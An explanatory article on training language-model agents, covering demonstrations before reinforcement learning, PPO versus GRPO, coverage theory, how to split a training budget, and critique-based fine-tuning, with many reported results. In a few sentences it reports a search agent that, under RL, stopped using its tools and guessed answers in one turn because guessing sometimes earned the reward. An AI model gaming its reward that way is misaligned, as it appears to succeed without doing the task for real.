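# Demonstrations before reinforcement learning in language-model agents: effects on speed and bias, and how to split the budget

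## How agents are trained by imitation and then by reward

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several turns in an environment such as a website, a text game or a code repository. Developers often train one in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recorded solutions produced by people, programs or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks itself, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

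Imitating a stronger model is a common way to train an agent, according to *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026). A demonstration guides every action. However, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can be expensive to collect and that synthetic ones carry over the teacher's gaps and biases. RL needs only a way to score attempts, not worked solutions. A trainer therefore has to decide how much of the budget to spend on imitation before RL starts, and consider how the imitation will affect the RL that follows.

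### A task, turn by turn

*TextWorld* (2018) introduced a generator of text adventure games, in which the computer describes a scene and the player types commands. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) print one such game in full in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The agent reads that it is in a studio with a locked chest and a keycard in a wall case. Its goal is to get a calendar out of the chest. This takes four commands: take the keycard, unlock the chest, open the chest, take the calendar. After each command the game prints what changed, and at the end the agent receives a reward of 1.

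The text the game prints is an observation, and the agent's command is an action. A turn is one observation and the action that follows it, and an episode is one complete attempt at the game. The observations never reveal the whole game. For example, the agent may read that there is an exit to the north but can't see what lies beyond it, so it has to base each command on the history so far. Wang and Ammanabrolu also gave their agents no list of valid commands, so the agents had to find wording that the game would accept.

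Software tasks have the same structure but run longer. The agent observes the output of shell commands, and its reward depends on whether tests pass. An episode can take up to 80 turns, according to *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

### The two objectives

Both stages adjust the same thing, the model's policy. Write π_θ(a | h) for the probability that a model with parameters θ types command a after history h. SFT minimises this loss:

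$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big]$$

D is the set of demonstrations, cut into pairs of a history h and the command a that the demonstrator typed next. E is the average over those pairs. If the model gives the demonstrator's command a probability of 10%, that pair adds 2.3 to the loss; at 90% it adds 0.1. A command consists of several tokens (words or pieces of words), and each one contributes to the loss, which is why people call SFT a dense signal. The game's text is part of the history and adds nothing to the loss.

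RL maximises a different quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a task from the training set X, τ is an episode that the current model plays on that task, and R(τ) is the episode's reward. The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly the penalty applies. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that trainers add the penalty because a model can otherwise overfit to the reward. The reference is usually the model that RL started from. In a warm start, RL begins from a model already trained by SFT on demonstrations, so the penalty pulls the agent back towards the habits it learned by imitation.

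*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both methods and restates an algebraic result that SFT is equivalent to RL with an unusual reward. The reward is 1 divided by the probability the model currently gives the demonstrated response, and zero for every other response. If the model would produce the demonstrated response once in a million tries, the reward is a million. SFT can therefore teach a model to do things it almost never does. Ordinary RL lacks this multiplier and can't reinforce a command the agent never tries, which is the main argument for starting with demonstrations.

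### How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

A reward of 1 at the end of the keycard game doesn't show which of the four commands led to it. The two RL algorithms that matter most here handle this problem differently.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, learns a value function, which predicts from any point in an episode how much reward is still to come. An action's advantage is how much better things went than predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Once the value function is reasonably accurate, its prediction should rise sharply when the agent picks up the keycard, so that command gets credit three turns before the reward arrives. Wang and Ammanabrolu's version does this for each token.

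PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides an action's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no limit.

GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value function. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible first command in a failed game is penalized as much as the rest.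 If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Murphy estimates that learning a value function alongside the policy takes twice the time and memory, which is a serious drawback with large models. GRPO instead requires the environment to restart from the same point for every attempt in the group, which is easy for a maths question but harder for a multi-turn environment. The choice between PPO and GRPO can determine whether training works at all. On small TextWorld games, Wang and Ammanabrolu raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15% to 88% with PPO, but only to 18% with GRPO. The gap was smaller with 7 billion parameters, where PPO reached 98% and GRPO 79%. On software tasks, GRPO raised their 8-billion-parameter model from 4% to 22%.

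### Whose data, and why mistakes compound

PPO and GRPO train on-policy, on data the model has just generated. SFT on demonstrations is off-policy because the data come from another source. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* comes close to isolating the effect of this difference, though on single-answer maths problems rather than agent tasks. It compared two runs that fine-tuned a model only on correct answers, one using answers from a frozen copy of the starting model and the other using answers from the current model. The runs performed about equally early on, when the two sources were nearly the same model, but the run using the current model's answers later did much better.

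Off-policy data are a bigger problem for an agent than for a maths solver, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the classic analysis. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, it would ideally make about Tε mistakes over T steps. In the worst case it makes on the order of T²ε, because a single early mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. With ε at 1% and T at 50, that means as many as 25 mistakes instead of an average of half a mistake.

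In the keycard game, the demonstrator types all four commands in the studio. An agent that types "go north" first ends up in another room carrying nothing, and the demonstration doesn't help it there.

Ross and colleagues proposed a fix called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. RL addresses the same problem without an expert, since the agent's training data includes its own mistakes. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, classify the methods by who supplies the situations and who supplies the actions. The teacher supplies both in SFT, and the student supplies both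 in RL. In DAgger, the student increasingly supplies the situations while the teacher still supplies the actions.

The T² figure is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss above. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the quadratic growth disappears if the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. If the total reward is also bounded, as with a single reward of 1 at the end, their bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. Language models do use the same parameters at every step, but it is much less certain that a small open model can exactly represent the far larger one it copies.

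Measurements on software agents show that imitators drift from their teacher. Lauffer and colleagues took two models that had already imitated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran them and Claude 50 times each on ten problems, and compared numerical summaries of their histories turn by turn. The gap between the imitators and Claude narrowed until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and kept widening after that. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since two good ways of fixing the same bug would also widen it.

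Li and colleagues compared action probabilities instead, on histories that a 4-billion-parameter student had produced. The student's divergence from its teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to roughly 0.126 as the student kept training on the teacher's episodes. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. The DAgger-style agent also resolved 27.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 22.9% for the SFT agent.

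### The prior, and the two questions it raises

A prior is the set of action probabilities that a model brings to RL. It has two separate sources, pretraining and demonstrations. Pretraining on general text can supply the fact that keycards open locks, even without any examples from TextWorld. With no TextWorld demonstrations, Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved 15% of the small games, and their 7-billion-parameter one solved 65%. Demonstrations supply the rest, including the command format and the teacher's particular way of playing. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Wang and Ammanabrolu's starting model solved nothing, so they trained it for one pass over 300 demonstrations before RL.

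In this literature, "no demonstrations" means no demonstrations of the task at hand. The Qwen2.5 models in those experiments are the "Instruct" versions, which their developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Starting from demonstrations could easily make RL both faster and narrower. The model finds rewarded attempts sooner, so it starts learning sooner. But SFT makes the teacher's route more likely by making other routes less likely, and RL then seldom tries them. How much this matters depends on whether RL can recover those routes. *DeepSeekMath* reports an early and discouraging result. RL made the model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not raise pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, so RL seemed to pick among solutions that the model could already reach. The result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on two maths benchmarks,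 but if agents behave the same way, RL will probably not recover a route that SFT has nearly eliminated.

The second question is how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and RL. The answer depends on whether the budget is measured in annotated examples, money, or compute (processor time). Annotated examples are scarce when few people can solve the task. If the budget is money, demonstrations and RL data can be compared by a cost ratio, which is the price of one demonstration divided by the price of one unit of RL data. Both stages use compute, but RL uses a lot of it because the model has to generate many attempts.

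Published comparisons blur the different kinds of budget. The "data budget" in Wang and Ammanabrolu's TextWorld experiment is really a money budget of 1,000 units, in which a demonstration costs as much as ten RL episodes. They chose that ratio to represent human effort, although TextWorld produces its solutions automatically. The budget doesn't include compute. The model made one pass over the demonstrations and then trained with RL for 100 epochs, so a game counted once in the budget may have been played a hundred times.

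Li and colleagues ask which method trains more stably under a matched compute budget, but they match the number of effective training samples, which take different amounts of compute. A DAgger sample needs a new student attempt and a teacher's answer at every turn, while any number of students can reuse an SFT sample once the teacher has recorded it.

The best split for a budget measured in one unit, such as money, can be a poor one when the budget is measured in another, such as processor time. A team that gets free demonstrations from a program but has few processors has reason to use more imitation than a ten-to-one price would suggest, while a team that pays engineers by the hour and has idle processors has reason to use less.

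## Deciding whether an agent needs demonstrations first

Spending the whole budget on RL is simplest, but it works only if the starting model already succeeds occasionally, because RL reinforces the model's own successful attempts. Wang and Ammanabrolu's model never succeeded on ALFWorld before they added a brief SFT stage. The gains they report from the RL that followed imply a success rate of about 47% after SFT.

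### How often a group of attempts is useful

Let p be the probability that the model solves a given task in one attempt. If GRPO makes eight independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1−p)^8 and all succeed with probability p^8. In both cases every advantage is zero. The probability that the group mixes successes and failures, and so teaches the model something, is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

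| Success rate on the task | Useful groups | Episodes played per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | about 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 17% | 77% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 99% | 8% | about 100 |

*LatentRevise* (2026) calls a task "zero-hit" when none of the sampled attempts passes. Those attempts still use compute, which adds up quickly on long software tasks.

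A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. The update therefore depends heavily on one episode and reinforces any pointless commands in it.

The table is symmetrical, so a prior can also be too strong for the training tasks. An agent that solves each task 95% of the time produces as few useful groups as one that solves each task 5% of the time. If imitation has already raised an agent's success rate to 95%, the trainer needs harder tasks for RL.

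The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average success rate in it overestimates the share of useful groups. If a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, for which the table gives 99% useful groups, but none of its groups will be useful. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a 31-billion-parameter agent that writes database queries. The agent answered about 71% of the benchmark's development questions correctly. If it had had a 71% chance on every training question, over 99% of its groups of 16 would have contained both right and wrong answers. Usually only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups in a training step did, because the agent tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time.

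### Coverage, and what the theorems assume

Coverage is a measure of how much probability the starting model gives to good solutions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, π* is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, and "sup" means the largest value over all tasks x and responses y. If the best policy gives some solution a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.0005, the ratio is 1,000. The starting model has to generate roughly that many samples before it produces a good one by chance.

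The paper's main negative result is that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model must draw on the order of C_cov samples, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The KL penalty and the number of features set a cap on this requirement. The proof uses a problem with a single good response that is hard to find. The learner can either keep sampling until the response appears or search blindly through parameter settings, which takes exponentially long in the number of features.

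This limit is on computing time, not on the amount of reward data. An existing algorithm called XPO deliberately seeks out unfamiliar responses, and the number of responses it has to score doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. PPO explores only by sampling from its current policy, and for simple methods like this, poor coverage also increases the number of attempts that must be scored. The theorem assumes that only a final linear layer learns, and it describes the worst case, so a particular task may be much easier.

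Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse basic policy-gradient training, which is closer to what PPO and GRPO do. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the starting model is no better than random guessing, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding each correct token as it comes removes this exponential growth. They assume that training updates only a linear layer, that each task has exactly one correct response, and that a clear margin separates each correct token from the alternatives.

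Suppose that the agent in the keycard game picks the right command 10% of the time at each of the four turns and gets no second chances. It wins one game in 10,000. With a reward after every correct command, it would need about ten tries per command, or 40 in all. Demonstrations that raised the chance at each turn from 10% to 60% would raise its win rate to 13%, and two thirds of GRPO's groups would then be useful. Real TextWorld agents have better odds because they can recover from a wrong command, but a modest amount of imitation can still matter a lot on long tasks because the chances at each turn multiply.

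Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied where coverage comes from. They define a coverage profile, which compares a trained model π̂ with the source of its training data, π_D:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Cov_N is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. If Cov₁₆ is 0.3, then 30% of the source's responses are at least 16 times less likely under the model.

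They prove that a low profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their central theorem is about maximum likelihood, the objective behind both pretraining and SFT. It shows that the profile falls as the number of training examples grows, with a bound that does not explicitly depend on response length. Like Foster, Block and Misra's bound on imitation errors, the theorem assumes that the model can represent its data source exactly.

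Imitation gives the model coverage of whatever the demonstrator does, so the theorem supports using SFT to prepare for RL, but not judging that preparation by the SFT loss. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's coverage got worse while its divergence from the data kept falling. The theory also mainly concerns single responses to a prompt, and agents that receive new observations between actions are a harder case.

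### The choice of algorithm changes the answer

The success rate at which RL stalls varies. Wang and Ammanabrolu used four RL algorithms to train the same models, without demonstrations, on small TextWorld games that take four commands to win and on larger ones that take eight.

| Game and model size | Start | PPO | RLOO | Reinforce++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1.5 billion | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% | 18% |
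| Large, 1.5 billion | 1% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Small, 7 billion | 65% | 98% | 97% | 72% | 79% |
| Large, 7 billion | 28% | 72% | 47% | 33% | 36% |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. Reinforce++ normalises rewards across the whole batch.

PPO took the small model from 1% to 59% on the large games, where the other three algorithms made no progress. Someone who had tried only GRPO might well have concluded that the agent needed demonstrations.

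A plausible explanation for PPO's lead on the small games is that it assigns credit more finely to individual commands. A shortage of useful groups doesn't explain the gap, because at a success rate of 15%, nearly three quarters of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. RLOO also learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, yet it reached 51% where GRPO reached 18%.

The comparison has some weak points. Another of their tables gives PPO 80% instead of 88% from the same 15% start. They report a search over training settings only for PPO, where success after 30 epochs ranged from 43% to 90% even among the eight best settings. The only group size they state for GRPO is four, for a different model. With groups of four and a success rate of 1%, only 4% of groups are useful. Better settings might have improved GRPO's result somewhat, but they seem unlikely to have closed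 a gap of 70 points.

### Agents trained by RL alone

The best-known argument for skipping SFT comes from problems with a single correct answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a large pretrained model and got strong reasoning in mathematics and code. The model's text was often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned its successor, R1, on a few thousand worked examples before RL. Those examples mainly made the output readable, since RL had already got started without them in R1-Zero.

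Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the idea to multi-turn software work. It started with Qwen3-32B, which its developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions. The model then trained by RL on 4,500 software tasks, with eight attempts per task and a reward of 1 only if the selected tests passed. In 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The run took six days on 64 H100 processors.

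Together AI also tried starting from demonstrations, fine-tuning four versions of Qwen3-32B on episodes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. None of them improved over 100 iterations of RL. The fine-tuned versions scored slightly below a rival agent that resolved 40.2% of the issues, so imitation alone had already brought them close to the score that RL alone reached. The team reports the attempt as a failure but doesn't diagnose it, so it's hard to know whether the demonstrations had narrowed the model or the RL settings didn't suit it.

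In the same write-up, the success of RL depended on the tasks. On two other collections of software problems, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, the model often failed every attempt in a group, and RL brought little improvement. The collection on which RL worked had enough problems that the model could solve at each stage of training.

Agents with an SFT stage have since scored higher on this benchmark. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists several that started from Qwen3-32B, as DeepSWE did. One trained only by RL resolved 39.4% of the issues, one trained only by SFT resolved 52.6%, and one trained by both resolved 54.6%. The teams used different data and tools, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, but they do show that RL alone was no longer competitive among open agents of that size by early 2026.

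On other tasks, RL without SFT has failed outright:

- *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 4-billion-parameter model on multi-turn tool use. The reward collapsed towards zero and stayed there. From an SFT checkpoint, it rose steadily.
- In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a search agent trained only by RL stopped using its search tools late in training and guessed an answer in a single turn.
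- *VepAgent* (2026), which predicts events in videos, called its tools less and less often under RL alone, so its developers added an SFT stage.

The search agent's failure differs from that of a run whose reward stays at zero. If guessing sometimes earns the reward, RL can reinforce the habit of skipping the tools. The initial success rate doesn't reveal this problem. Demonstrations help by making tool use common enough for its effect on reward to show up during RL.

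A prior strong enough for RL can also come from earlier training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without examples of tool use, then given the same SFT. RL was more stable and reached a higher level with the examples. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), RL raised a model's pass rate on terminal tasks from 37.8% to 46.1%, although the model had seen no demonstrations in the test's command format before or during RL. After RL, the test software still rejected about three of the model's replies per trial for formatting errors, and SFT on demonstrations eventually cut that to 0.11. So demonstrations helped mainly with the format, and RL could make progress before the model had learned that format.

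Imitation may be a better use of the budget even when RL could start without it. *T1* (2026) reports on a terminal agent whose starting model already solved 20.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, enough for most groups of eight attempts to be useful for RL. SFT raised that to 28.3%, and RL then raised it to 38.0%. These figures don't show how far RL would have got without SFT.

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) ran the missing comparison on a simpler problem, producing the right tool calls. They trained six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with SFT, with GRPO, or with SFT on half of the examples and GRPO on the other half. Before this training, the models already got between 20% and 78% right, depending on the dataset. On test examples from the dataset used in training, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two and the combination in one.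 On the other datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than one percentage point.

Those models produced one reply at a time, which the scorer compared with a reference answer, and never acted in an environment. Because the reward required a reference answer for every example, the trainer already had the demonstrations and saved nothing by skipping SFT. A software task with a test suite but no recorded solution is a much better candidate for RL alone.

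### Tasks on which every attempt fails

Kakkar and colleagues targeted their demonstrations at the tasks RL couldn't learn. Their agent answers a question about a database by writing a SQL query. It can run trial queries, inspect columns and search stored values over up to eight turns. They first sampled 16 attempts at each training question and picked out the questions with no correct attempt.

For those questions, they showed the model the reference query and had it write reasoning that led to that query. They kept a trace only if its final query returned the right result and the reasoning didn't reveal that the model had seen the answer. For easier questions, they used the model's own correct attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets and tested each combination of stages on 1,534 new questions.

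| Training | Correct on one attempt | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| SFT | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| RL | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 74.3% | 81.9% |

RL alone made the agent more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes, but hardly changed how many it could solve at all. *DeepSeekMath* found the same pattern on maths problems, while this agent uses tools over several turns. SFT raised pass@16 more, adding about 67 questions to those the agent solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the gain remained after RL.

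The benefit for single attempts is much less certain. Adding SFT before RL raised one-attempt accuracy by 0.66 percentage points, or about ten questions, a gain that could easily disappear in a second training run. Someone who plans to run the agent once per question may find the demonstrations weren't worth the effort. They are more useful for a system that can make many attempts and check them, or before a longer RL run that could turn the wider coverage into reliable answers.

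Partial credit is one alternative to demonstrations when an agent almost never succeeds. Wang and Ammanabrolu's software agent went from 4% to 4.2% when it was rewarded only for passing the whole test suite, but it reached 22% when the reward was proportional to the share of tests passed. With partial credit, two failed attempts can get different rewards, so the agent can still learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

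Partial credit doesn't always help, though. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a language model on a graph-search task that it initially never solved. They tried published methods that use denser rewards, encourage varied attempts or assign credit more precisely, but none raised the model's success rate above zero. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set did, with no change to the RL algorithm. The task was a reasoning puzzle, not an agent task.

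Some evidence suggests that easier tasks help agents in the same way. After PPO training only on small TextWorld games, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent solved 12% of the large games, compared with 1% before training. At that rate, the share of useful groups of eight on the large games would rise from 8% to about 64%. Where a program can generate easy tasks, as in TextWorld, training on them is probably cheaper than paying for demonstrations. The difficulty of real software bugs can't be set in advance, so a trainer would have to find easy ones by testing.

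### Measuring before buying

The decision should start by measuring how the starting model performs on its training tasks. The trainer takes a random sample of tasks and has the model attempt each one 16 times, with the prompt, tools, turn limit and sampling temperature that RL will use. For 300 tasks, this takes 4,800 episodes, about as many as nine updates in DeepSWE's training, which used 512 episodes per update.

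Average pass@1 (the success rate per attempt) and pass@16 (the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts) give a first indication of whether an agent needs demonstrations. If pass@1 is low and pass@16 is much higher, RL has successes to learn from and can probably start without demonstrations. If both are low, the model rarely solves the tasks even in 16 attempts, so RL has few successes to learn from. If both are high, the model has little left to learn from these tasks, and the budget is better spent on harder tasks than on demonstrations.

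The next step is to sort the tasks by success rate and treat each band separately, because an average doesn't show which tasks the model always solves and which it never solves. The share of tasks with mixed results also directly estimates what fraction of the groups of 16 will be useful.

Tasks with no successes need checking before anyone pays for demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, recommends that a trainer facing zero reward first check the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the reward for correct formatting. An agent that solves the task but words its answer in a way the scorer can't read will appear to have no ability. Reading 20 failed episodes should be enough to catch this.

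Sixteen straight failures also don't establish that a model can't solve a task, since a model with a 17% chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about one time in 20. For 64 straight failures to be equally likely, the chance of success on each attempt would have to be below 5%. It therefore makes sense to run more attempts on the tasks with no successes, and only on those.

Demonstrations are most justified for tasks where the agent's success rate remains at zero, as are easier variants and partial credit if the environment allows them. If only a few tasks are at zero, the trainer can leave them out, run RL on the rest and test them again later, because the agent may be able to solve some of them with skills learned on easier tasks.

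When the success rate is between about 1% and 5%, the choice depends on how much demonstrations cost relative to episodes. A useful group takes about 100 episodes at 1% and 24 at 5%. If a demonstration costs as much as ten episodes, raising the success rate from 1% to 5% would save enough on a single useful group to pay for seven or eight demonstrations, so a small set could quickly pay for itself. If episodes are nearly free, as in a text game on idle processors, the trainer can run more of them, and should try PPO before concluding that RL alone won't work.

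If the agent's starting success rate is above about 5%, RL has enough to learn from, and a short trial run is the natural next test. The trainer should track how often the agent uses its tools as well as its reward, since the search agent in *Internalizing the Future* stopped using its tools only late in training. If tool use falls while the reward stalls, a small set of demonstrations of proper tool use is a sensible remedy, even though the starting success rate did not indicate a need for them.

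## Choosing which demonstrations to train on

Once a trainer has found tasks the agent can't solve, they must decide whose solutions the agent should copy. Copying a more capable model can make an agent worse. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, three small models were trained to imitate a stronger one on an online shopping task, and the success rates of all three fell.

### Four sources of demonstrations

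| Source | Situations it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human or program solutions | Those along one correct route | Skilled hours, or almost nothing if a program solves the task |
| Full episodes from a stronger model | Those the stronger model gets into | Teacher output for every turn, including episodes that fail |
| The agent's own successes | Those the agent already handles | 1/p episodes per success, on average, at success rate p |
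| Expert corrections of the agent's attempts | Those the agent gets into, including after its mistakes | The agent's episodes, an expert to review or continue them, and sometimes reference answers |

TextWorld's automatic solutions take almost no effort to produce but, as in the keycard game, they don't help an agent that has left the correct route. Episodes from a stronger model are messier and may include recoveries, but only from the mistakes that the stronger model makes.

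An agent with a 5% success rate needs an average of 20 episodes to produce each success, and it produces none on the tasks that most need demonstrations. Training on its own successes is also close to what RL already does. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that SFT on filtered successes maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when the reward is success or failure. The agent's own successes are more useful for preserving its existing abilities while it learns from another source's demonstrations.

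Expert corrections come closest to what the agent will face because, as in DAgger, they are made in states the agent itself reached. The expert can supply a single better action, an explanation, or several turns of play.

### Learning from critiques of the agent's own mistakes

*Beyond Corrected Actions* introduces critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), in which an expert explains the student's mistakes as well as correcting them. The expert is Gemma 4 31B. The students are Gemma 4 E2B, Gemma 4 E4B, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and the expert model itself. The training data come from five steps:

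1. The student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. The expert reviews every turn and marks it right or wrong. It sees information hidden from the student, such as the reference actions and the scoring criteria.
3. For a wrong turn, the expert writes a one-sentence critique in the student's voice, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation". It then gives the action that the student should have taken.
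4. The training example keeps the wrong action in the history, followed by a message that a coach has flagged it. The student learns to produce the critique and then the corrected action.
5. For a correct turn, the student learns to repeat its own action, with a tenth of the weight.

The coach exists only during training. At test time the student acts alone and doesn't criticise itself.

The team tested CAFT in two multi-turn environments. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent searches for a product, selects options such as size and colour, and clicks "Buy Now". It succeeds if the item meets every requirement in the customer's request. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders while following a written company policy. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks.

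| Environment and student | Untrained | Expert's full episodes | Corrected actions only | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Gemma E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| τ²-bench, Gemma E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| τ²-bench, Nemotron 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 31.6% | 58.9% |

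Copying the expert's full episodes on WebShop left every student at 15% to 19% success, although the expert succeeded 53.1% of the time. The trained students kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. The team suggests that they had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. The SFT loss can be low despite this failure, because the expert clicks "Buy Now" only once in an episode and searches or browses on most other turns. A student can therefore imitate nearly every turn well and still never finish. The expert also failed 47% of the time, so anyone copying its episodes should at least remove the failed ones.

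The same approach worked on τ²-bench, where it slightly beat CAFT for both small Gemma students. An equal mix of expert episodes and CAFT data did even better for those two, reaching 53.7% and 60.1%. For Nemotron, the mix reached only 56.0%, below CAFT alone. A trainer could not have predicted these results from the expert's own success rate, and so has to test the student after a small SFT run.

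#### How much the critique adds

Across all eight combinations of student and environment, CAFT beat training on corrected actions by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of that average comes from Nemotron on WebShop, which gained 27 points. The other seven combinations gained an average of 5.6 points.

More surprisingly, training students on the critiques without the corrected actions worked better than the reverse in all eight combinations. The team has no theory of why. Perhaps a critique states a rule that applies to many tasks, such as checking a customer's identity first, while a corrected action may apply to only one customer's order.

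The method also helped when Gemma 4 31B criticised its own attempts. Its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. The model still had the hidden task information when it wrote the critiques, so it was not relying on reflection alone.

The method depends on that information. When the expert judged τ²-bench attempts without it, the three small students scored 7.5 points lower on average, and Gemma E4B reached only 44.7%, compared with 42.4% before training. WebShop already stores the target product for each request, so getting the information takes no extra work there. On τ²-bench, the reference actions amount to a worked solution for every task, so a team that lacks them may have to produce something close to a demonstration before it can get good critiques.

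Training on the student's own correct turns also helped. Nemotron's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 60.3% to 53.2% when the team left those turns out, and to 54.7% when it raised their weight from a tenth to a half. Training only on mistakes seems to worsen the model's performance on the ordinary turns that make up most of an episode.

A second round of attempts and critiques raised WebShop success by another 5.3 points on average, but two of the four students got worse on τ²-bench.

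CAFT reduced the kind of mistake it targets. On WebShop, the expert would have corrected an untrained Nemotron about six times per episode and a CAFT-trained one fewer than three times. But when the expert replaced the flagged actions during the test, the trained model succeeded 75% of the time and the untrained one 81%. The trained model's remaining mistakes were apparently harder for the expert to catch or repair.

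#### Reinforcement learning from three starting points

The team then ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-bench with Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. One run started from the untrained model, one from the model that had copied the expert's episodes, and one from the CAFT model. All other settings were the same.

The run that started from expert episodes earned more reward on the training tasks than the run from the untrained model, but its held-out success was no better. The CAFT run finished about 5% above both. It matched the best held-out result of the run from the untrained model after about 60 steps, or roughly 31,000 episodes at 512 per step. Producing the CAFT data had taken only 1,664 episodes.

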